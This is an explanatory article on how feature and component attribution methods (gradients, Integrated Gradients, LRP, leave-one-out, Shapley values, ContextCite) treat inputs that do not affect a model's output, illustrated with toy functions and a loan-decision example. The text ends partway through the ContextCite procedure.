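# Which inputs count as causes of a model's output, and how attribution methods exclude idle contributors

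## What attribution scores measure, and four ways an input can be idle

In machine learning, attribution means dividing the credit for one output of a model among the things that produced it. A bank may want to know how much an applicant's income counted in a model's decision to refuse a loan, and a doctor may want to know which part of an X-ray led a classifier to report a tumour. An attribution method gives each item that might deserve credit a number, called its attribution score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort the methods by what they score. Feature attribution methods score parts of the input, such as image pixels, table columns or the words of a prompt. Component attribution methods score parts inside the model, and data attribution methods score its training examples.

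Much of what goes into a model makes no difference to a given output, and we would expect an attribution method to score those inputs at or near zero. The hard part is identifying them.

### From an input to a single number

A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output by means of a large set of fixed numbers, its weights, which training has set. For a simple loan model, x is a short list of facts about the applicant and f(x) is one score. Language models take more explaining. Most of them are transformers, which first cut the text into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026). The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention layer, in which several attention heads move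 information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector, which serves as a running total. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

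p(t) = exp(l(t)) / Σ exp(l(j)), summing over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each position, so an analyst attributing an output must first pick one quantity to explain, called the output metric. Even the small model trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives 50,277 logits at each position. The metric can be the logit of the token that the model produced, that token's log probability, or a logit difference, which is one token's logit minus another's and equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

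The choice of metric can change which components get credit. Suppose an attention head leaves the logit of the right answer at 5 and lowers the logit of a wrong answer from 6 to 3. The head scores zero if the metric is the right answer's logit, but it scores 3 if the metric is the logit difference, which rises from −1 to 2. The head is the reason the model answers correctly. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a relative metric because some components help the right answer only by lowering the logits of the others. The choice of metric made less difference to the accuracy of a fast gradient-based estimate of component scores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found errors of about 39% with the logit difference and about 41% with either probability or log probability.

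Scores also need a point of comparison. An applicant's income of 40,000 counted for a lot compared with an income of zero, perhaps, and for nothing compared with the average. The baseline is the reference input or value that stands for a feature being absent. Among the common choices that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list are an input of all zeros, the population average and, for images, a blurred copy. Many methods then require the scores to add up to the difference the input made:

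φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

where φᵢ is the score of feature i, d is the number of features and x′ is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show with a two-line example how much hangs on x′. Take f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, both give each input a score of ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ differs from its reference value, and under Integrated Gradients the scores become 0 and 1. Neither calculation contains an error.

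Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading such scores as causes in the world. A high score for income does not show that a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay. Attribution can at most show what made the model produce this output.

The same scheme applies to a model's components, which are internal parts such as attention heads, MLP layers, neurons, or learned features. A learned feature is a pattern of activations that a second network has learned to pick out. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a directed graph in which a fixed rule computes each internal variable from the variables that feed into it. An intervention sets one variable to another value and runs the rest of the graph from there. To represent a component's absence, methods often use the value it takes on a different prompt. Measuring every component this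 way takes one run of the model for each, and a complete account of how n components act together would take 2ⁿ runs, so many methods estimate the effects with gradients or learn which components to keep.

### Why a causal path to the output is too weak a test

Once the model is represented as a graph, a natural definition of a cause is any item from which a chain of computation leads to the output. In a transformer, nearly everything meets this definition. Attention lets each position read from itself and every earlier position. By the final position of a prompt, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes it, every earlier token has had a chance to affect the activations from which the model computes its next token. In a forty-page contract followed by a question, each comma has a path to the first word of the answer. Nearly all the weights also meet the definition, because the model applies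 the same matrices at every position regardless of the text. The exceptions are small, such as the stored vectors for vocabulary entries that do not occur in the prompt.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such a graph can become. The researchers replaced the MLP layers of a language model with learned features, only about a hundred of which were active at any token position, and drew an edge for each direct effect of one active feature on another. Even for short prompts, the graph could have millions of edges. They then pruned it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lost about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained, and a pruned graph often still had hundreds of nodes. Requiring only a path to the output would have excluded almost nothing, so the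 researchers chose a cutoff for influence to decide which nodes to list as causes.

### Four kinds of idle contributor

An idle contributor is an input or component that gets credit for an output it did not help produce. Contributors can be idle in several ways, and a method that detects one kind of idleness can miss another.

An input is unread if changing it never alters the model's output, whatever the values of the other inputs. In f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, the input x₂ is unread. So is a token that comes after the position whose prediction an analyst is explaining, since attention does not reach forward. Two of the axioms that Sarpong and Commey collect cover this case. One, from the theory of path-based methods, gives a score of zero to any feature on which f does not depend. The other, from game theory, gives zero to a null player, meaning one who adds nothing to any group of players. Neither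 axiom applies to a feature that matters at even one combination of inputs.

An inactive contributor is one that the model can use but did not use in this case. For example, a web shop's price formula looks up the customer's country in a table of tax rates. For a customer in France, the Danish rate is inactive, although it would affect the price for a customer in Denmark.

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer citing them, is a less tidy example. The model may also have the fact stored in its weights. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took answers that contained a checkable value, such as a date, replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages, and put the question to the model again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that the answer came from its weights. Across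 six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of such claims. In the four models that cited reliably, 89% to 100% of the claims answered from the weights still carried a citation. The rates depend heavily on the false value. For one model, they rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. An absurd date may itself cause a model to fall back on its stored facts, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about the original run, where passage and weights agreed.

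Most parts inside a model are also normally inactive. A common type of neuron outputs zero, and so has no effect downstream, when its input is below a threshold. A piece of a weight matrix has no effect when the activations it would respond to are missing. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of their small language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which were ever used, and trained a second network to predict which pieces they could remove on a given input without harm. On average, 205 pieces, or 2.1%, were necessary at each token position. But some of the other 97.9% must have had some effect, because running only the necessary pieces raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the full model had reached after about 12% of its training.

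An input is shared background when the output depends on it but every alternative output under consideration depends on it just as much. If the logit of one answer is a + b and the logit of another is b, then b raises both equally and cancels in their difference, a. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the internal features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. So if the question is why the model wrote "Austin" and not "Sacramento", the word "capital" is shared background and "Dallas" made the difference. If the question is why it wrote "Austin" and not "Texas", "capital" may be what made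 the difference. An input is therefore shared background only relative to a foil, the alternative output with which the actual one is contrasted.

A contributor is redundant if it is sufficient for the output but something else is also sufficient. For example, the function f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) still outputs 1 if you set either input to zero. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in long documents. One report gives the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" as 92% in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and does so again on page 34. The study tested four models on questions like this one that they had answered correctly. When it masked the location that a benchmark lists as the source, the models still answered 76% to 94% of the questions correctly. When it masked every location of the fact that it had found, they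 answered 20% to 53% correctly. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop was large for all four.

Whether redundant contributors are idle is disputed. The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, neither the chart nor the sentence on page 7 caused the answer, and neither did either of the two on page 34. Yet the model often fails to give that answer when all of them are masked. If we keep one copy and call the others superfluous, the choice of copy is arbitrary. Yuan and colleagues point out that masking cannot show which copy the model relied on, since no combination of masks distinguishes two regions that state the same thing.

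### The case of Alice and the bank

A bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man, and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies. The bank rejects her, and nobody looks at her credit. The case comes from Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the bank's rule is

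f = male × good credit,

where f = 1 means a loan. Alice sits at (0, 0).

| Applicant | Male | Good credit | f | Did the bank check credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | 1 | 1 | 1 (loan) | Yes |
| Man, bad credit | 1 | 0 | 0 (rejected) | Yes |
| Woman, good credit | 0 | 1 | 0 (rejected) | No |
| Woman, bad credit (Alice) | 0 | 0 | 0 (rejected) | No |

Changing only Alice's gender or only her bad credit would not have gotten her the loan, but changing both would have, which makes it unclear whether one or both caused the rejection. The bank does use credit, which decides the outcome for every man who applies, but Alice's credit was inactive because the bank checks gender first and had already rejected her. The last column of the table is not part of f, however, and without it the two inputs are symmetrical. Each is sufficient for a rejection, so both look redundant. A second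 bank could make the same decision on every applicant by checking credit first and gender only when the credit was good, in which case it would never look at Alice's gender.

Attribution methods rely on five tests of a cause, and the tests do not all treat Alice the same way. On the sensitivity test, an input is a cause if a small change in it would change the output metric. On the removal test, an input is a cause if replacing it with its baseline changes the output. On the internal intervention test, a component of the model is a cause if setting it to another value and running the rest of the model from there changes the output. On the minimal-set test, an input is a cause if it belongs to a set of inputs, all of them needed, whose change would have prevented the outcome while chosen other facts of the case stayed the same. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under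 Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this test to neural networks. On the contrast test, an input is a cause if it favoured the actual output over a named alternative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a logit difference as the output metric for this test.

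## Gradient methods: sensitivity as the test of a cause

The sensitivity test depends on how the output metric f responds to a small change in an input xᵢ. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures this directly, as the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises f by about 0.03. The derivatives for all the inputs make up the gradient.

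The case for using the gradient is strong, partly because it is fast to compute. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so a computer can work back from the output and obtain every derivative exactly. One such backward pass covers all the inputs. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a backward pass on a language model at 0.027 seconds, against 0.069 seconds for the forward run that produced the output. Deleting the words of a prompt one at a time would take a forward run for each word. Deletion also needs something to fill the gap, and the resulting input may be unlike any the model was trained on, whereas the gradient describes the model's behavior at the actual input. Inputs the model does not use score exactly zero, because the output's derivative with respect to them is zero everywhere.

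### Saliency and gradient × input

Saliency, the oldest gradient score, is the size of the derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. Researchers first used it to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In a language model, each token enters as a vector, so it has one derivative for every number in the vector. Liu and colleagues score the token by the Euclidean length of the vector of these derivatives. This score is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the token's vector shifts slightly in any direction.

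Saliency ignores how large the input is. Gradient × input takes that into account:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the point (1, 100), the output is 53. Saliency gives 3 and 0.5, while gradient × input gives 3 and 50, which sum to the output. Analysts of linear models have long multiplied coefficients by feature values in this way, and the gradient is the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network.

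Gradient × input gives a score of zero to any input coded as zero. For example, when the man with bad credit applies to Alice's bank, the bank looks at his credit, and good credit would have gotten him the loan. The rule is f = male × good credit and his inputs are (1, 0), so the derivative with respect to credit is 1, but gradient × input is 1 × 0 = 0. If the bank had stored bad credit as 1 instead, the same rule would be male × (1 − bad credit), and his credit would score −1, although the bank's decision would be the same.

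### When a real cause has a flat gradient

A local slope can miss a large effect where the function has leveled off, a problem known as saturation. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens. At x = 1 the output is 0.993, and x is responsible for all of it, since f(0) = 0. But the derivative there is 5e^(−5), or 0.034, and gradient × input gives the same number. Next to inputs with ordinary scores, x would look idle.

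*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient score drops to exactly zero. The function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that, so its derivative at x = 2 is 0.

Language models have flat regions partly because they use softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). If the model gives its next token a probability of 99.9%, that derivative is about 0.001, so gradient scores computed from the probability are tiny. An analyst can avoid this by using the logit as the output metric. But attention heads also use softmax to weight the positions they read from, and the flat regions this creates remain whatever output metric the analyst chooses.

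A defender of the sensitivity test can accept all of this. If x falls from 1 to 0.9 in the first example, the output falls by only 0.004, close to the 0.003 that the gradient predicts. The test is therefore correct that a small change to x would now have almost no effect. It gives the wrong answer only if the question is how the output came to be 0.993 instead of 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients for this second question. The method starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

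IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative with respect to xᵢ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in xᵢ from the baseline to the input. For the saturated function with baseline 0, the integral of 5e^(−5α) from 0 to 1 is 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993, which is the whole change in the output.

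In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. A single step, taken at the input with a baseline of zero, gives gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. With their summation rule, the saturated function gets a score of 0.58 after five steps, 0.87 after 20 and 0.985 after 300. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and using more steps if they do not.

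### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, takes another way around flat gradients. It divides the output itself among the inputs by passing it back through the network one layer at a time. The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x). Every neuron then passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. Under the epsilon rule, its relevance is

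Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε) ] Rⱼ,

where ε is a small constant with the same sign as the sum it joins.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. With ε at zero, they receive 6 and 2. If they had contributed 3 and −2.99, the denominator would be 0.01, and they would receive 2,400 and −2,392. Setting ε to 0.1 reduces these to about 218 and −217, but loses 7.3 of the 8 units. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, except for the share that ε and the biases absorb. Biases are constants that neurons add to their sums.

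The basic rule correctly assigns no relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero, because that neuron contributes nothing. But some variants of the rule can assign relevance to an input that doesn't affect the output. Let h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ and f = h₁ − h₂, so that f = x₁. At (1, 1), the basic rule gives x₂ a relevance of 1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, which cancel. A common variant counts only positive contributions, so it sends all the relevance through h₁ and gives x₁ and x₂ half each.

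Conservation is hard to maintain in transformers because they multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. Take f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). Gradient × input gives each input 1, for a total of 2, though the output is 1. The same double counting occurs in an attention head, which multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight that itself depends on the text. *Playing the network backward* describes one remedy, which holds the attention weights fixed and passes relevance only through the information that the head moves. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that the first approach passes no relevance through the attention weights. As a result, a question word that made the head attend to a particular name gets no credit for doing so.

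According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP can be implemented as gradient × input by changing the backward pass only through the non-linear layers.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues thought that experiments could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they set out conditions that any method should meet. Four of these conditions are relevant to idle inputs.

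- **Sensitivity (a).** If an input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- **Sensitivity (b).** If the function does not depend on a feature at all, the feature scores zero.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.

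Integrated Gradients meets all four axioms wherever the integral exists. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives short proofs. A feature the model ignores has a derivative of zero all along the line from the baseline to the input, so its integral is zero. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Implementation invariance holds because derivatives depend only on the function. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness, since if only one feature differs from the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole difference in output.

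| Method | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Completeness | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Not in general | Yes | In special cases, such as a linear model without a constant term | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Adds up to f(x), less what ε and biases absorb | Not in general |

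The last entry rests on a pair of networks that Sundararajan and colleagues constructed, which compute the same function but get different LRP scores.

Of the four kinds of idle contributor, these axioms exclude only unread inputs. Completeness can even make a method less useful for studying small changes to an input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024, in a theorem discussed by Arora and colleagues, that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model would respond to changes around a given input. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The saturated function helps show why such methods can fail. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 0.993, which correctly describes the change in output as x increases from zero but is useless for predicting the effect of cutting x by 10%.

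### Alice's rejection

For Alice, at (0, 0), the gradient of male × good credit is zero for both inputs. The derivative with respect to gender is her credit, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to credit is her gender, also 0. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so neither input is a cause of her rejection under the sensitivity test.

Under Integrated Gradients, the result depends on the baseline, the applicant we compare Alice with. The natural choice is an applicant who got the loan, a man with good credit, at (1, 1). Along the line from him to Alice, both inputs equal 1 − α, so the derivative with respect to each is also 1 − α, and its average is ½. Each input changes by −1, so gender and credit score −½ each. The scores sum to −1, the difference between a loan and a rejection. If the baseline is Alice's own point, (0, 0), neither input changes and both score zero.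 Both also score zero with the other two baselines, a man with bad credit and a woman with good credit.

The even split comes from the choice of a straight line. Suppose we instead go from (1, 1) to (0, 0) by changing gender first. The output drops from 1 to 0, and changing credit afterwards does nothing, so gender scores −1 and credit 0, which matches the bank that checks gender first. The opposite order gives credit the whole −1, which matches the bank that checks credit first. Both sets of scores satisfy the four axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and in 2017 they claimed that it is the only path that does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later researchers found counterexamples, and they prove a corrected version that also requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change.

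Adding up gradients along a line can also attribute influence to an inactive input. Suppose a bank rejects both a woman with good credit, at (0, 1), and a man with bad credit, at (1, 0). With the man as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns −½ to the woman's gender and +½ to her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. The +½ comes from points between the two, which represent partly male applicants who don't exist but for whom credit would make some difference. The plain gradient at her own position is zero for credit, which agrees with what the bank did.

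Redundant inputs cause a different problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The two inputs are equal all along the line between these points, where f has a kink and therefore no derivative, so the scores are undefined. If x₁ is raised to 1.01, it receives the entire score of 1.01 and x₂ receives zero, even though x₂ alone would have given an output of 1.

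### Choosing the baseline

Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), an input equal to its baseline always scores zero, even if the model relies on it. With a black image as the baseline, a common choice for photographs, black pixels get no credit even when the classifier recognised a black cat by its colour. Gradient × input also gives a score of zero to any input whose value is zero, and so does the epsilon rule of LRP, because such an input contributes zero to every neuron it feeds.

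The choice of baseline can change a score's sign as well as make it zero. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which most features' Integrated Gradients scores had different signs with a zero baseline than with an average baseline.

Supporters of the method reply that when people blame something for an outcome, they always compare it with a case in which it was absent, and that the baseline makes this case explicit. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they used a vector of zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Sarpong and Commey go further and call baseline dependence correct behaviour, provided that researchers state the baseline and do not present their scores as the only possible ones. Researchers can also average over many baselines drawn from the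 data. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, Alice's gender and credit then score −⅛ each, because only one comparison in four gives −½.

These replies are convincing but incomplete. A score without a stated comparison has no clear meaning, and a baseline can remove shared background on purpose. If the baseline for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is the same prompt with "Dallas" replaced by "Oakland", every word the two prompts share scores zero, and "Dallas" gets all the credit for the difference. But the person who picks the baseline has then decided in advance which inputs are idle, so the method cannot discover that "capital" mattered.

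Recent work on language models has not settled on one baseline. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the vector of the padding token, which extends short texts to a standard length. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses the average of all the tokens in the model's written reasoning. For internal components, Arora and colleagues use values from a contrasting prompt. Ordinary language models do not learn to treat a zero vector, a padding token or an average of tokens as missing information.

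*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Steerling-8B, whose training gives attribution a baseline that the model already knows. Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing texts in which a mask marker hides some of the tokens, so it has a learned representation of a position that holds no information. This is the most principled answer so far to the problem of choosing a baseline, but it works only for models trained in this way, and users might also care about comparisons with something other than a masked word.

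### How the scores do on language models

Integrated Gradients was designed to correct the plain gradient, but on language models the evidence for an improvement is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models of one to four billion parameters. Using a thousand passages per task, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps did clearly better than gradient × input in one, came within 0.01 of it in five and did worse in six. The largest gap was on Gemma-3 1B, where replacing the top tokens from Integrated Gradients lowered the log probability by 0.69, against 1.56 for gradient × input and 0.42 for random tokens.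 Saliency for the correct token's logit never differed from gradient × input by more than 0.11.

Other comparisons have given different results. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* looked for the smallest set of reasoning steps that would preserve a model's answer. Integrated Gradients produced slightly smaller sets than the plain gradient, but the gain did not justify the extra computation, so the study kept the plain gradient. The study used only five integration steps, which recover little more than half of the true score in the saturated example. In *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer a model's behaviour, Integrated Gradients gave the most reliable scores on both text and image-and-text models.

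Saturation is therefore a real flaw, but it seems to matter less for ranking a prompt's tokens than the 2017 examples suggest. However, all these comparisons cover only the top-ranked tokens, so they give little information about whether a low-scoring token was idle or merely saturated.

High scores also need careful interpretation. When Liu and colleagues attributed a model's confidence in its prediction, the first tokens of the prompt got raised scores. They explain this by attention sinks, a pattern in which attention heads direct much of their attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. Changing those tokens may well affect the model's confidence, in which case the gradient is correct, but few people would call them reasons for the answer.

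Attribution patching applies the same formulas inside the model to estimate how the output would change if each component's activation were replaced with its value from another prompt. One backward pass again covers every component. Gradients become noisier in very large models, so *RelP* (2025) replaces the raw gradient with LRP rules, which makes the estimates more accurate with about the same amount of computation. Arora and colleagues still warn that gradient scores can miss components that affect the output under direct intervention.

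## Removal methods: a change in the output as the test

Removal methods are the most direct way to test whether an input mattered. They replace the input with its baseline, run the model again and record how much the output metric changes. Flat gradients don't distort the score, because the method measures the effect of the replacement instead of predicting it from the local slope. In the saturated example, where the slope was almost zero, removing x lowers the output by the full 0.993. Removal also needs no access to a model's weights, so an outsider can test a commercial model by sending it altered prompts. An input the model doesn't read scores exactly zero, and anyone can check a score by repeating the removal.

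### Leave-one-out

The simplest version removes one input at a time and puts it back before removing the next. Researchers call it occlusion when it covers patches of an image and leave-one-out when it deletes pieces of text. The score of input i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline x′ᵢ).

If the baseline for Alice, the woman with bad credit, is a man with good credit, replacing either input alone still leads to a rejection, so both score zero. The same happens with f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), where either input alone keeps the output at 1.

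The method does better with the woman who has good credit. When she is compared with a man with bad credit, her gender scores −1, because a man with her credit would have gotten the loan. Her credit scores 0, because she would still have been rejected with worse credit. This fits the bank's decision, which never considered her credit, whereas Integrated Gradients gave her credit a score of +½.

### The Shapley value

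Leave-one-out tests each input only while all the others are present. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a broader comparison in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. When researchers apply it to a model, the players are the n inputs, which together form the set N, and a coalition S is any subset of them. The value of a coalition is how far the output moves from the baseline when only the inputs in S take their actual values:

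v(S) = f(inputs in S at their actual values, the rest at baseline) − f(x′).

The empty coalition has a value of zero, and leave-one-out is v(N) − v(N without i). The Shapley value compares v with and without input i for every coalition of the other inputs and takes a weighted average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

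If the players join one at a time, the weight is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore what i adds when it joins, averaged over all orders. *Compositional RL* (2026) gives this explanation for teams of language models.

Alice has two inputs, so there are two orders in which to change them. Each starts from the man with good credit, whose loan application succeeds, and changes one input at a time until both match hers.

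| Order | Change when gender switches | Change when credit switches |
|---|---|---|
| Gender first | −1 | 0 |
| Credit first | 0 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −½ | −½ |

Integrated Gradients also gave −½ each, but it used applicants who were partly male. The Shapley value uses only the kinds of applicant that exist, but half of its average comes from an order that does not match the bank's. For the woman with good credit, compared with a man with bad credit, it gives gender −½ and credit +½. The +½ comes from the order that improves the man's credit before changing his gender, so it reflects the fact that good credit would have gotten him a loan, not anything about the woman's application.

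Four axioms single out the Shapley value, and no other rule satisfies them all:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N), the whole change from the baseline.
- **Symmetry.** Two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Null player.** An input that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- **Additivity.** If the output metric is a sum of two metrics, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

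The null-player axiom is the one that excludes idle inputs. The formula satisfies it because when v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, every difference in the formula is zero, and so is their weighted sum φᵢ.

The guarantee applies to the game v, which depends on how the analyst fills in missing inputs. One way of filling them in can give a nonzero score to an input that the model never reads.

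### Why a score of zero does not show that an input is null

A null player always scores zero, but other inputs can also score zero when their effects in different coalitions cancel.

An input can have a Shapley value of zero even when the output depends on it. The smallest example has two binary inputs, with f equal to 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, although changing either input alone always changes the output. Leave-one-out detects the dependence, since removing either input raises the output from 0 to 1.

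*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives larger games in which a method assigns zero to every player. In one three-player game, a coalition is worth 1 if it is the first player alone or the other two together, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are zero. In another, only the second player alone and the third player alone are worth 1. Removing any one player from the full group changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives three zeros. But the second and third players have Shapley values of 1/6 each, and the first, who can only lower a coalition's value, has −1/3.

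If the game is monotone, meaning that adding a player never lowers a coalition's value, a Shapley value of zero does show that the player is null. None of the differences in the formula can then be negative, so their average is zero only if every difference is zero. A leave-one-out score of zero doesn't show that a player is null even in monotone games, as f = max(x₁, x₂) demonstrates. Text is not monotone, because a sentence, like the word "not", can make an answer more likely in one context and less likely in another.

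### How efficiency spreads credit over a long prompt

Efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to the whole change in the output, which lets an analyst say that one sentence accounts for a third of it. Suppose a model answers a 40-sentence prompt correctly only if every sentence is present. By symmetry and efficiency, each sentence gets 1/40 of the change. If instead all 40 sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, each again gets 1/40. Leave-one-out gives every sentence the whole change in the first case and zero in the second. So an analyst cannot tell from a sentence's small Shapley value whether removing that sentence alone would change the answer.

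The Shapley value can give a small score to a token that is idle in the full prompt, because it averages the token's contribution over coalitions (subsets of the prompt's tokens), and most coalitions are texts with many pieces missing. The model might ignore a preposition in the full sentence but rely on it once half the neighbouring words are gone, and the Shapley value includes that contribution. In a prompt of two thousand tokens, few scores may be exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff for calling a token idle. Even a feature that is logically irrelevant to a decision can get a high score.

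Scoring sentences instead of tokens gives fewer and larger scores, but the scores then depend on how the text is grouped. If three sentences each suffice for an answer, each gets a third of the credit. Merging the first two into one unit raises the third's share to a half, although neither the text nor the model has changed. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across different groupings.

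Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added player. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides a computer's energy use among the requests it serves together, counts 255 runs for 8 players and about 4.3 billion for 32. The full calculation is infeasible for a prompt of ordinary length.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

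To run a removal test on a language model, researchers choose which units to remove, often sentences, and a number to compare across runs. Most use the probability of the original answer. They delete a sentence from the prompt and compute the probability the model now assigns to that exact answer, which takes one forward pass and generates no new text. The logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Because Shapley values are additive, a unit's Shapley value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the individual tokens.

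Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, made this practical for long contexts. They distinguished sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, no source supports the statement, but the misread sentence caused it. Their method looks for causes, in four steps:

1. Make random versions of the context, each of which keeps or drops every sentence with equal chance.
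2. For each version, compute the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences are present, and use its weights as the scores.

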